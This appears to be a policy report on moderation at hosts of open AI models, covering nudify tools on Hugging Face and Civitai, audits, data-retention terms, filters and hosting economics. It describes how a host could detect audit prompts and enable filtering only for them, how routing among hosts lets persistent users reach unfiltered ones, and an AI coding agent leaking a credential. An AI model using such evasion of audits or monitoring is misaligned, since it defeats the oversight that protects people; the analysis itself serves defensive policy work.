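Hugging Face could have found the copies with little effort by comparing its files with a list of the deleted models' hashes. Civitai identifies each file by its hash, a code calculated from the file's contents, so an exact copy has the same hash on any site. 404 Media's reporter located the models by searching the archive site for hashes and other details from the researchers' list of deletions. A hash comparison would have missed any file that an uploader had altered slightly.

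The company's rules were less clear than Civitai's new ones. They prohibited sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly forbid models that reproduce a real person's appearance. Two of the copied models depicted Vladimir Putin, which someone might want for satire, but most depicted female celebrities.

Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes material that clearly broke Hugging Face's rules, including a model for making sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance. That model had been up for almost five months, since before Civitai's ban, so not all of Hugging Face's problem came from Civitai's users moving there. Hugging Face removed some of the models after Transformer sent it the links, but left others up and did not ban the main uploaders. Its spokesperson said staff were always working to identify such content and invited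 people to report it.

In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported more such tools. One user had uploaded more than a dozen adapters for making nude images of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. Hugging Face had removed some or all of the material from most of the accounts that Transformer reported in 2025, including the model of the actress, but most of the accounts still appeared to exist. The company was evidently willing to delete material that others reported but did much less to look for it.

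### The audit of Hugging Face Spaces

Someone who can't install an image generator has little use for an adapter, but Hugging Face also offers Spaces, applications that its users build and anyone can run in a browser, often for free. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examined these applications for the European non-profit AI Forensics. By July 2026 there were 1.5 million Spaces. Some could turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude one, and anyone could find them by searching for applications tagged as adult.

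The researchers first looked for safeguards. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The sample contained nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from Senator Margaret Hassan published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), so about 15 had a filter, in most cases the one that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022.

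This method can miss safeguards that are not in the Space's own code. The underlying model may refuse some requests, or the Space may send them to an outside service with its own filter. The language model may also have misread some of the code, and the report gives no error rate. These problems could change the 3% somewhat, but they are unlikely to hide widespread filtering.

The researchers then tested whether nine models that powered the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces would produce nude images. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for a topless version with a plain six-word prompt. Seven produced one. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

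The researchers prompted the models behind nine Spaces, and seven of the models undressed the woman. Some accounts of the audit, including Hassan's letter, mistakenly say that the Spaces themselves did this. Most of the Spaces would probably have given the same result, since hardly any had a filter, but that is an inference. Testing nine models with one prompt can show that the capability is common among popular editors, but not how common it is across the site.

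To find out what people wanted from such tools, the researchers published decoy image-editing Spaces with no hint of adult content and recorded what users asked for. The Spaces always returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model classified the requests, and the researchers checked some of the classifications by hand.

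| Kind of request | Share | Number implied |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| To undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% of the previous row | 622 |
| Sexual request targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Celebrities and other recognisable people accounted for only 3.6% of requests. The last row of the table implies that 4.9% of all requests targeted a minor, slightly more than the "up to 4.5%" that AI Forensics gave in a later note.

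Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a minimum because they did not advertise the Spaces as sexual, but it could also be too high. Users who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again, and removing exact duplicates would not catch that. The researchers deliberately recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so the 1,081 requests may have come from far fewer people. People whose requests Gemini or ChatGPT had refused would also be more likely than others to try an unfamiliar editor. It was also unclear how many of the people in the pictures were real. Even so, a host whose image editor receives hundreds of requests like these in a week can't treat abuse as rare.

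Hugging Face said that it took the report seriously and would act on any failures under its existing moderation practices, according to Estado de Minas' *Plataforma Hugging Face é acusada de hospedar modelos de IA* (2026). But it rejected the claim of a "systemic" absence of moderation and said that the methods produced many false positives. False positives could affect the classification of source code and prompts, but they don't explain the seven models that produced topless pictures.

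According to Hassan's letter, the company had also reportedly admitted a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools. It reportedly said filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Filtering the whole platform is difficult because each Space runs whatever code its creator wrote. OctoML could filter every picture because they all passed through the single service it ran.

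AI Forensics responded with a different kind of control, a program that tests whether an image-editing Space can undress the person in a photograph. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes the program, which must check that the returned image is sexual and that the face still matches the original, and free software exists for both checks. The researchers could run such tests automatically because 83% of the 55 most popular image editors used Gradio, a toolkit that lets other programs send requests to the application.

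In August 2026 the program found several Spaces that could still undress people. The researchers did not publish how many Spaces the program tested or how often it was wrong. They acknowledge that it misses some kinds of abuse, such as sexual poses in which the person stays clothed.

Their program tests applications instead of filtering users' requests, so it doesn't disprove Hugging Face's claim. But it shows that the company could have tested popular image editors regularly and taken down those that failed until their creators added a filter. A creator could cheat by blocking only the test pictures, but most had not added even the free filter, which suggests that neglect was more common than determined evasion.

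The audit led governments to get involved. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that France's high commissioner for children had referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French service for reporting illegal online content. Hassan asked Hugging Face to say by 20 August how many tools it had identified and removed. In November 2026, after Nvidia bought the company, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that Hugging Face had removed one model advertised for cyberattacks but left up others with similar descriptions, so moderation still seemed to be case by case.

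### Paid nudify services

Other businesses sell the finished picture to people who would not look for a model. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* examined 20 popular nudify websites and found that most explicitly offered to undress women. Some only removed the clothing, while others put the person in a sexual position. The sites accepted credit cards, cryptocurrencies and other forms of payment.

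Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, found sites selling monthly subscriptions or virtual coins. A growing number could turn a single photograph into a short explicit video. The sites also reached customers through mainstream platforms, including those of Apple, Google, Meta, Telegram and X, so these companies have some power over the trade even if they never run the models.

Much less is known about the models and servers behind these sites, though early ones used altered versions of Stable Diffusion. Bouchaud and Semenzin say such tools typically run on cloud services rather than on the customer's device. Some company must therefore be renting out the machines, but customers see only the website. Civitai's users could likewise have kept making pictures without hearing of OctoML if reporters had not obtained its messages. A regulator would probably need payment records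 or help from cloud companies to trace a nudify site to its host.

App stores have removed some of the most blatant products. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) studied remaining apps that put one person's face on another person's body, which their makers present as harmless fun. They found 420 apps and could test 155. In each, they tried four combinations of uploaded AI-generated faces and nude bodies.

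About 70% of the face-swapping apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested had no technical safeguard against making nude images (80% on Apple's store and 59% on Google's). None of the apps described itself as a nudify tool, so a store that searched only for suspicious descriptions would have missed them all. The researchers did not try to defeat any filters, so a more determined user might also be able to make nude images with the remaining 30%. The test covered only still images and apps that accept any two pictures, and it can't show which apps used open models. Face swapping is also possible with older and smaller models than Stable Diffusion, and withholding the weights of newer image generators would not stop people from using those.

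### What made hosts act

All of these companies had warning of the abuse. OctoML's staff had discussed it among themselves, and Hugging Face had received links to offending models a year before the audit. OctoML added a filter only once its staff's written discussions became public, and Civitai banned models of real people only when it risked losing the ability to take payments. Hugging Face removed particular items after reporters pointed them out, a small step that left its general practice much the same.

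Payment companies had the strongest effect because they threatened all of Civitai's income. A host loses a little money when it refuses an abusive customer, but it can go out of business if it loses its payment processor. In terms of Commey's formula, the threat made the host bear much more of the harm its service caused. But a processor protects its own reputation and has no particular reason to distinguish consensual or satirical material from abuse. Civitai's ban removed fan art along with the tools for making non-consensual intimate images.

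Pressure from payment companies may also work less well elsewhere. Nudify sites that accept cryptocurrency could keep operating without cards, although they would probably lose some customers. Hugging Face's main business is not pornography, and neither Transformer nor 404 Media reports any threat from its payment providers. In June 2026 its chief executive announced that its annualized income had passed $100 million. A large business customer or a regulator might have more influence over such a company than a card network.

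How much abuse moves elsewhere depends on who is making the pictures. Skilled users could save Civitai's adapters and run them on their own computers, so deleting the public copies mainly inconvenienced them. People who need a free editor in a browser have fewer options, and a filter on the popular Spaces would block many of them until they found another service. Users of these free editors may also be the larger problem for people who are not famous. Civitai's deleted models mostly depicted celebrities and internet personalities, while nearly all the requests in the decoy test concerned people the researchers did not recognise.

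## What hosts of open language models check

A host of an open language model could apply most of the controls found in a closed API, because filters, logs and bans need only a server. The main evidence for which controls hosts apply is what they publish about their own services. Hosts describe in detail how long they keep prompts but disclose much less about how they identify customers, what they filter and whom they ban.

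### Default terms

OpenAI normally keeps its API logs for up to 30 days. Customers need its approval for zero data retention (ZDR), under which a company stores no prompts or answers after processing a request. Approved customers must make sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI still scans their uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for staff to review. If it needs to investigate a severe risk, it can notify a customer that ZDR no longer applies to certain models, then keep and review whatever its classifiers flag.

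Several independent hosts give customers zero data retention without asking for a reason. Together AI's *Zero data retention* says that prompt storage is off by default for new organisations. This default is recent, since an earlier version of its *Privacy and security* described storage as the normal setting. Fireworks AI promises in *Zero Data Retention* not to log prompts or answers for open models unless the customer opts in, although one of its interfaces keeps conversations for 30 days unless the customer opts out. DigitalOcean stores no inputs or outputs from agents that customers build on its platform, whichever model the agents use.

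Abliteration.ai is named after a technique for removing a model's refusals. The company promises on its *Zero Retention* page that it never writes prompts to disk, even for debugging. Amazon Bedrock's terms depend on the model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* requires customers who use Claude to follow Anthropic's usage policy, and Amazon may keep Fable 5.1 prompts for review because of Anthropic.

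| Company | Keeps prompts by default | Filtering it describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (closed API) | Up to 30 days | Automated checks, including image scans |
| Together AI | No, for new organisations | Optional, switched on by the customer |
| Fireworks AI | No, except in one interface | None in its retention policy |
| DigitalOcean | No, for agents | Guardrails that customers can add to agents |
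| Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the model | Optional, configured by the customer |
| Abliteration.ai | No | A "Policy Gateway" that enforces configured rules |

Together AI and Fireworks AI do not disclose in these policies whether they verify customers' identities. Together AI requires customers on its "Limited" tier to add a payment method before they change their privacy settings, which links the account to a card but does not show who is sending the requests. Hosts may check identities to prevent fraud without publishing how, so the lack of disclosure is only weak evidence that they do no checks. Microsoft's customers can reach Kimi K3 through Fireworks AI, but Fireworks AI's retention policy does not cover which of the two companies filters their requests or closes their accounts.

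Hosts reserve the right to ban customers. According to ConductAtlas' *Fireworks AI Terms of Service*, an automated summary, Fireworks AI may suspend an account with or without notice or cause. Together AI's terms, which ConductAtlas quotes, make customers responsible for their content and the model's output. These clauses don't show how often hosts close accounts for abuse. A host that keeps no prompts would also find it hard to gather evidence against a customer, because afterwards it has only metadata such as token counts and timestamps.

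Developers that host their own open models have stricter terms. Mistral's *Zero data retention* requires customers to give a legitimate reason for wanting ZDR, and the company may refuse. Meta's *Data commitments* allows the company to use Llama API customers' data to enforce its acceptable use policy. Two companies are too few to establish a rule, but a developer may suffer more from a scandal than one host among twenty because its name is on the model.

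### Filters that customers can leave off

Hosts have offered safety filters for years. In December 2023, Together AI's *Filter responses of any model with Llama Guard* (2023) announced that customers could add Meta's safety classifier to any of more than 100 open models by including one extra setting in a request. Together AI's *VirtueGuard* (2025) advertised a commercial alternative that responds in 8 milliseconds, by the vendor's figure. Such filters help a firm that wants to keep its tenants' chatbot polite, but they won't stop a customer who is planning fraud, because the customer can leave them off.

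Some hosts advertise that they add no controls. Together AI's *Privacy and security* says the company does not "force system prompts, or layer censorship on top" of other developers' models. This statement follows a passage about DeepSeek, so it may partly respond to concerns about Chinese political censorship. It also means customers get the refusals the developer trained into the model. NEAR AI (2026) goes further and advertises "private, uncensored models" for finding software vulnerabilities before attackers do. Security professionals have good reasons to want such models, as Hugging Face found when American models would not help it investigate a break-in, but they would also be useful to attackers.

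A host that wanted a compulsory filter could use an existing one. Besides OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, it could choose Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* describes as a 12-billion-parameter classifier for text and images. NVIDIA also publishes its own classifier, for which *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* lists 23 categories of unsafe content and nine languages. These two classifiers are small compared with the models they would guard.

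Their accuracy is a bigger obstacle than their size. Mozilla.ai's page on *Llama Guard* reports an F1 score of 0.84 on a set of moderation examples. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged items that are really harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Harmful requests are much rarer in real traffic than in a typical test set, which lowers a filter's precision. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 84% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In a million requests, it would catch 840 harmful ones and flag 49,950 harmless ones. A host that blocked every flagged request would lose its customers. It could instead send flagged requests to a larger classifier, as Anthropic does, but training one well would require examples of real attacks, which a host with ZDR does not collect.

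### One model at 23 hosts

Buyers may assume that a model behaves the same wherever it runs. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, tested part of that assumption with data from AI Ping, a Chinese service that measures hosts and routes requests to them. The data included requests routed through AI Ping in the last three months of 2025, the hosts' listed prices, and tests of the hosts' interfaces. AI Ping listed 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3.1.

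Hosts' listed prices for popular models were mostly within 5% of the developer's. Speed and reliability varied much more. Some hosts handled over a million calls with fewer than 0.3% slow responses, while others had close to 5% on less traffic. Hosts also set different limits on how much text the model could take in at once, so a long contract might fit at one host but not at another. For DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing among hosts made text generation about 90% faster on average than going directly to the developer.

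Several of the researchers disclose that they work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe routing matters. The researchers did not publish the threshold for a "slow" response, so outsiders cannot reproduce the figure for slow responses. Almost 90% of the requests came from within China, and hosts elsewhere may differ.

The study measured price, speed and reliability, but did not test whether any host refused a harmful request. It found that some hosts report a failed request as a success and return an empty answer. An outsider who sent a prohibited prompt and got an empty answer therefore could not tell whether a filter had blocked it or the server had crashed.

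Li and colleagues also caution that a host may have compressed the model, fine-tuned it or added a safety layer without changing its name. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a host is serving the model it names by sending the host the same prompts many times and comparing the spread of answers with that of a trusted copy. The test can show that the host's version behaves differently, but not which change caused the difference or whether the host intended it.

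A dishonest host could also recognise the test. Wu and colleagues describe a host that sorts each incoming prompt x with a detector h and responds as follows:

- if h(x) = 1, the prompt looks like a test, and the host uses the genuine model;
- if h(x) = 0, the host uses a substitute.

A host could defeat a safety audit with the same trick, by switching on its filter only for questions from well-known collections of harmful prompts. Auditors can make this harder by writing new questions, but the host still reads each one and may guess that it is a test.

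### Why the weakest host matters

An aggregator turns differences between hosts into a problem for all of them. Suppose ten hosts receive equal shares of the requests for a model. Nine block every request for help with a certain crime, and the tenth blocks none. If host i receives a share sᵢ of the traffic and blocks such a request with probability bᵢ, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

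1 − (Σ sᵢbᵢ)ⁿ

A single attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, but a user who tries twenty times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, provided that the aggregator keeps choosing hosts at random and nobody bans the user. Nine careful hosts therefore offer little protection against a persistent user.

Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, advises people who care about privacy to pick hosts they trust and tell OpenRouter to use only those. An abuser can use the same setting to pick a host with no filter, and may then succeed on the first try.

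OpenRouter's default routing favours hosts whose requests rarely fail, which could penalise hosts that filter prompts. If a host reports a blocked prompt as an error and OpenRouter counts it as a failure, the host will lose traffic to competitors that filter less. A host could avoid this by returning a normal answer that explains the refusal.

An aggregator such as OpenRouter could also solve the problem. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), an article on the privacy site anoni.net, notes that each company that forwards a request can see the full prompt and answer. OpenRouter could therefore run one filter over everything it forwards, or drop any host that fails a safety test, as it has already dropped hosts over privacy.

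### The decoy secrets

From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to popular AI services, many of them through resellers and aggregators. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake keys to an empty AWS account. Nobody had a legitimate reason to try the keys, so any attempt to use one showed that somebody had read a prompt, and the key identified which one. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reported breaches at three providers and cases in which providers ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings.

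According to the German blog post *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), none of the three hosts knew about its breach until Dragos told it. In the largest theft, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, so the thieves were probably copying traffic as it arrived. In two of the breaches, some stolen requests carried the zero data retention (ZDR) setting, which limits what the host saves but doesn't stop an intruder from reading prompts as they pass through.

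Dragos also found a marketplace that sent each request to the cheapest seller. Some sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. These sellers found details of test servers in the prompts and tried to log in to those servers. Dragos did not name the marketplace.

Three days after Moore's report, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. Each endpoint is one provider's connection to one model. OpenRouter is adapting the decoy method to keep testing, and it wants evidence from providers before it restores their status. It did not name the three providers it removed, but Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, writes that they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMI Cloud and Phala.

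The removal was serious for at least one of these hosts, Phala, which had received most of its traffic from OpenRouter. That traffic was up to 75 billion tokens a day, about 0.3% of the roughly 25 trillion that OpenRouter processes daily. An aggregator can evidently put pressure on small hosts, as payment processors did on Civitai. So far OpenRouter has used that pressure to protect customers' data, and its announcement does not require hosts to screen for abuse. Protecting data and screening for abuse can conflict. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, explained after the tests that its security-monitoring system had been extracting web addresses from forwarded prompts and automatically visiting some of them, even for requests marked ZDR. MiniMax has since switched the system off for the affected routes.

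### Monitoring without keeping prompts

Customers have good reason to want zero data retention (ZDR), because stored prompts can leak. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Together AI had saved samples of customers' prompts to three models for testing, and that an AI coding agent published a credential that gave access to them. An intruder downloaded the samples, including five of the planted keys. In the same month, Fireworks AI disclosed its second security incident, which exposed some chats from the office software Notion, according to *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026). An archive of prompts kept to detect abuse would also be a target for theft.

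A host that doesn't archive prompts can still filter each one before discarding it, but it cannot easily spot someone who splits an attack into many innocent-looking requests. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its checks compatible with zero data retention examine each interaction alone, and that some serious risks show up only across several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic addresses this by requiring 30 days of storage for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while OpenAI is testing an alternative.

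OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, keeps the prompts in encrypted storage that the customer controls. Software reviews them over time for patterns of misuse. The customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. This works well when the customer is, say, a bank with one rogue employee. If the customer is the abuser, the alert warns them, and OpenAI must decide whether to close the account without seeing any of the content. A host of open models could build something similar, but customers would have to accept the extra work of running the storage when they could use a competitor that doesn't require it.

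### A filter inside a protected machine

Some hosts promise that they cannot read prompts. They run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a machine whose hardware keeps its data hidden from its owner. Miller explains that the hardware signs a certificate that identifies the running code. The user's software can check the certificate before it sends an encrypted prompt, and auditors can compare it with the published source code. A small program inside the machine then decrypts the prompt and passes it to the model.

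This stops the host's staff from searching prompts for abuse, but it need not stop filtering, because the prompt is readable inside the machine. A filter could work like this:

1. The program inside the machine decrypts the prompt and passes it to a safety classifier.
2. If the classifier approves, the model writes an answer, and the classifier checks that too.
3. The program encrypts the answer, or a refusal, and returns it to the user.
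4. The host receives only a short signal, such as the account number and the type of violation.

The host could then ban an account after several serious signals without reading any text. The machine would also have to keep an encrypted history to catch an attack spread over many requests.

The certificate would show customers and regulators that the filter was part of the running code, whereas they normally have to take a host's word that its filter is on. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these technologies can support strong guardrails without routine human access to prompts. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals and software updates. A user who is wrongly banned may have to reveal the prompt to contest the ban. Each improvement to the filter changes the code, so auditors have to check it again. If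 the host publishes the whole filter so that anyone can inspect it, attackers can practise against their own copy.

The certificate also shows only which code is running, not whether it is safe. Phala runs only TEE-based inference, but thieves obtained its prompts because the server was in a bypass mode meant for developers. At NEAR AI, an attacker exploited a flaw in the software that serves the model, and on 8 November could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI had never set a password on the vulnerable controls. Volunteer reviewers had pointed this out in August but missed the flaws that let the attacker exploit it. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that such hosts rely on, and a safety filter would run alongside that software.

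## Who earns money from hosting and whether it pays for safety

A host has to pay for filters, reviewers and identity checks out of what is left after computing costs. A developer that is the only seller of its model can charge far more than those costs, but a company that hosts an open-weight model usually can't, because other companies sell the same model.

### Why competition lowers prices

A developer pays for training once, but running the model costs money with every request. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) explains that buyers of a closed model pay for both the model and the computing. Publishing the weights makes the model itself free, so any company with suitable computers can sell access to it. If one host charges much more than the computing costs, another can undercut it and still make money. The developer has to match those prices or offer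 something extra, even though its competitors didn't pay for the training.

Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*, an analysis by an investment company, gives the margin m that a host earns from one graphics processor in an hour as

m = p · R · u − c

where p is the price per token, R is the number of tokens the processor can produce in an hour, u is the fraction of that capacity that the host sells, and c is the hourly cost of the processor. In July 2026 an Nvidia H100, a common processor for this work, rented for about $2.74 an hour. If it can produce 3.6 million tokens an hour and the host sells them all at $0.90 per million, the host takes in $3.24 and keeps 50 cents. If it sells only half, it loses $1.12. It breaks even at about 85%. A safety filter takes some of the processor's time, which lowers R, and a host that bans customers lowers u until others take their place.

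Demirer and colleagues recorded a rise from 27 to 90 hosts on OpenRouter, which came mostly from companies selling open models. Their count includes every host that had ever appeared, so fewer than 90 may have been active at the end of 2025. Competition was also uneven, since in the last month of the data 14 open models had at least ten hosts and 137 had only one.

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models, adjusting for their scores on a combined set of benchmark tests. In one version of the analysis, an open model's price was about 13% of that of a closed model with the same score (a difference of 2 in the natural logarithm of price). Other versions gave discounts of between 85% and 91%, and they summarise the discount as about 90%. Competition between hosts probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since open models may also be cheaper to run or worse in ways that the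 tests miss.

Prices for the same open model varied a great deal between hosts, and not all customers chose the cheapest one. Demirer and colleagues estimated from day-to-day price differences that a host that raises its price by 1% loses slightly more than 1% of its usage. They could not fully separate the effect of price from other influences, and customers may take longer than a few days to switch. But the estimate suggests that a host could add a small charge for safety without losing most of its business.

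Some hosts don't try to undercut the others. Galaxy found 18 sellers of the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenRouter. Five charged exactly $1.74 per million input tokens, while the cheapest, DeepSeek itself, charged $0.435. Seven hosts of Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, also charged identical prices, including Moonshot itself. These hosts seem to follow a list price and compete on speed and reliability, so some may be able to cover the cost of a filter without raising prices.

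### Shares and margins in 2026

Open models' share of the tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as a closed programming model from xAI became popular. These weekly figures come from Demirer and colleagues, although they also wrote that the share was consistently less than 30%. By mid-2026 the share had reached 75%, according to Galaxy.

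Nagle and Yue found that in 2025 closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter but earned more than 95% of the revenue, because they cost about six times as much as open models on average. If that price ratio still held in 2026, open models would earn only about a third of the revenue with three-quarters of the tokens.

OpenRouter is also a small part of the market, just under 1% by Nagle and Yue's estimate, and its customers are disproportionately start-ups and app developers. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". He has not seen the large cloud providers report how much of their usage goes to open models.

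Cost is a major reason for switching to open models. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, saw its gross margin fall from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026 because of what it paid for models. The margin turned positive after the company built a model on Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*). Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut its spending on tokens by 90% by sending prompts to open models, according to Galaxy. A host that raised its prices noticeably to pay for safety would be charging more to customers who came to it to save money.

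Even so, the larger hosts appear to earn healthy margins. Galaxy reports gross margins of 45–50% for hosts, three times the margin in its example. It attributes the difference to long-term deals for processors, fuller use of them, more efficient software, and customers who pay extra for speed. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates in its profile *Fireworks AI* that the host's gross margin is about 50% and that its annualised revenue was $800 million in May 2026. By August both Fireworks AI and Together AI had passed $1 billion, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026).

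Together AI's gross margin is about 45%, but that figure is a poor measure of the profits from hosting. Sacra's *Together AI* estimates that only 30–40% of the company's revenue comes from selling models by the token, and most of the rest comes from renting out processors. Gross margin also excludes expenses such as research and marketing, so a host with a 50% gross margin may still lose money.

The margins could also shrink quickly. Newcomer reported in 2026 that Baseten, Fireworks AI and another host, Modal, lease all their computing capacity. Some investors doubt that such companies can keep growing without owning it. According to Galaxy, by May 2026 the rental price of processors had doubled from its low point, and hosts could not raise token prices to match. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes hosts that struggled to find enough capacity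 for their customers and had begun buying their own processors.

Hosts pass much of what customers pay on to suppliers, and Galaxy estimates that about half goes to processor time. Maheshwari's *The Inference Market Map* reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of these processors, took in $75.2 billion from data centres in a single quarter of 2026, at a gross margin of 74.9%. Nvidia could easily afford to screen prompts for abuse, but a company that only sells processors never receives them. OpenRouter receives prompts and charges customers a 5.5% fee when they buy credit. That fee would bring in $55 million on $1 billion of purchases, enough to fund a substantial safety team.

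Some developers of open models also earn money from hosting. Galaxy reports that these developers give selected hosts the weights about ten days before the public release, in return for 15–30% of what each host then earns from selling the model by the token. Hosts accept because demand is strongest just after a release and they need time to prepare. A developer could also require a safety filter as a condition of early access, but this would put little pressure on hosts, since a host that refused would only have to wait about ten days for the weights.

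### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers for three hypothetical companies. An open host charges $1.00 per million tokens and pays $0.85 to serve them. A second open host has lower costs, which give it the 50% gross margin that Sacra estimates for Fireworks AI. A closed seller also pays $0.85 but charges $10. Each company considers two filters, one that adds 20% to the cost of serving and one that adds 1%. The added cost of Anthropic's classifiers has fallen from slightly above 20% to roughly 1%.

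| Per million tokens | Open host, thin margin | Open host, 50% margin | Closed seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1.00 | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| Serving cost | $0.85 | $0.50 | $0.85 |
| Margin without a filter | $0.15 | $0.50 | $9.15 |
| Margin with the 20% filter | −$0.02 | $0.40 | $8.98 |
| Margin with the 1% filter | $0.14 | $0.495 | $9.14 |
| Tokens a year to pay for a $3 million safety team, with the 1% filter | 21 trillion | 6.1 trillion | 0.33 trillion |

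The expensive filter raises the first host's cost from $0.85 to $1.02 per million tokens, so the host loses 2 cents on every million it sells. With the cheaper filter, it earns just over 14 cents. If it uses the cheaper filter and also hires a safety team for $3 million a year, it has to sell about 21 trillion tokens a year to cover the team's cost ($3 million divided by $0.1415 per million tokens). The closed seller needs to sell about one sixty-fifth as many to cover the same cost.

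Twenty-one trillion tokens is a lot for a small host. At its peak rate of 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter, Phala would have handled about 27 trillion in a year. With the first host's prices and costs, it would have had less than $1 million left for all its other staff after paying for the safety team. For Fireworks AI, $3 million is about 0.4% of the revenue that Sacra estimated in May. The largest hosts can therefore afford a safety team, but many small hosts probably can't.

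The first host could pass on the cost of the expensive filter by charging $1.17. Galaxy describes OpenRouter's default router as dividing a model's traffic among hosts in proportion to 1/p², where p is the host's price, although OpenRouter's own documentation also lists speed and reliability. Under that formula, a small host that raised its price by 17% would lose about 27% of its traffic. Passing on the cost of the cheap filter would add less than a cent to the price and lose the host under 2% of its traffic. So the cost of running a filter is a serious obstacle only if the filter is inefficient. A classifier of a fixed size also adds a larger fraction to the cost of each request for a small model than for a large one.

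The example omits training, a major cost for the closed seller. Alderson (2026), in *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)*, puts the cost of training a model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If the closed seller spent $500 million, it would have to sell about 55 trillion tokens to recover it, more than the first open host needs to sell to pay for its safety team. The safety team would add very little to that total, so a closed seller with enough customers to stay in business can afford one.

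It also leaves out customers who would pay for safety. If the first host sells 10 trillion tokens a year, the team costs 30 cents per million tokens. The margin covers 14 cents of that, so the host would need to charge about 16 cents more to break even. A hospital or a bank might accept a 16% higher price for a host it trusts, but a start-up that chose an open model to save money probably wouldn't.

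Other customers may leave because a filter blocks their harmless requests. A customer who uses 1 billion tokens a year contributes about $141 to the first host's margin and $9,141 to the closed seller's. The higher margin helps safety by letting the closed seller afford better controls, but hurts it because the seller loses far more money each time it bans a customer or drives one away.

### What happened to Stability AI

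Stability AI paid for the development of Stable Diffusion, a very popular open model, and earned little from it. The company raised $101 million at a $1 billion valuation in autumn 2022, shortly after the model's release, according to The Decoder. *Instability at Stability AI* reports that the company projected revenue of $11 million for 2023, about 7% of its projected costs of $153 million.

Most of the money went on computing. An internal forecast from October 2023, which Forbes obtained and Data Center Dynamics summarised, put that year's computing bill at $99 million. The company was $1 million short on its July payment to AWS and did not plan to pay the $7 million it owed for August. It also owed $1 million to Google Cloud and $600,000 to CoreWeave, another cloud company. The company's founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024.

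By then other companies had built businesses on Stable Diffusion, including Civitai and the makers of early nudify applications. A former employee told Forbes, as quoted by OSnews, that Stability AI's staff "may not have profited off of it, but the broader ecosystem benefitted". Any money Stability AI spent on filtering its own service did not control how customers used those other services.

Competition from other hosts is only one possible explanation for Stability AI's losses. The company also gave away a good deal of the computing it paid for. Slashdot's *Stability AI Reportedly Ran Out of Cash To Pay Its Bills* cites an outside researcher's estimate that one project, later cancelled, received at least $2.5 million worth over four months. Former staff and investors also described poor management and heavy spending without a workable plan to make money. Revenue would have had to be almost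 14 times as high to cover the projected costs. Without knowing how much others earned from hosting Stable Diffusion, we can't tell how much of that gap keeping the weights private would have closed.

### How Black Forest Labs divides its models

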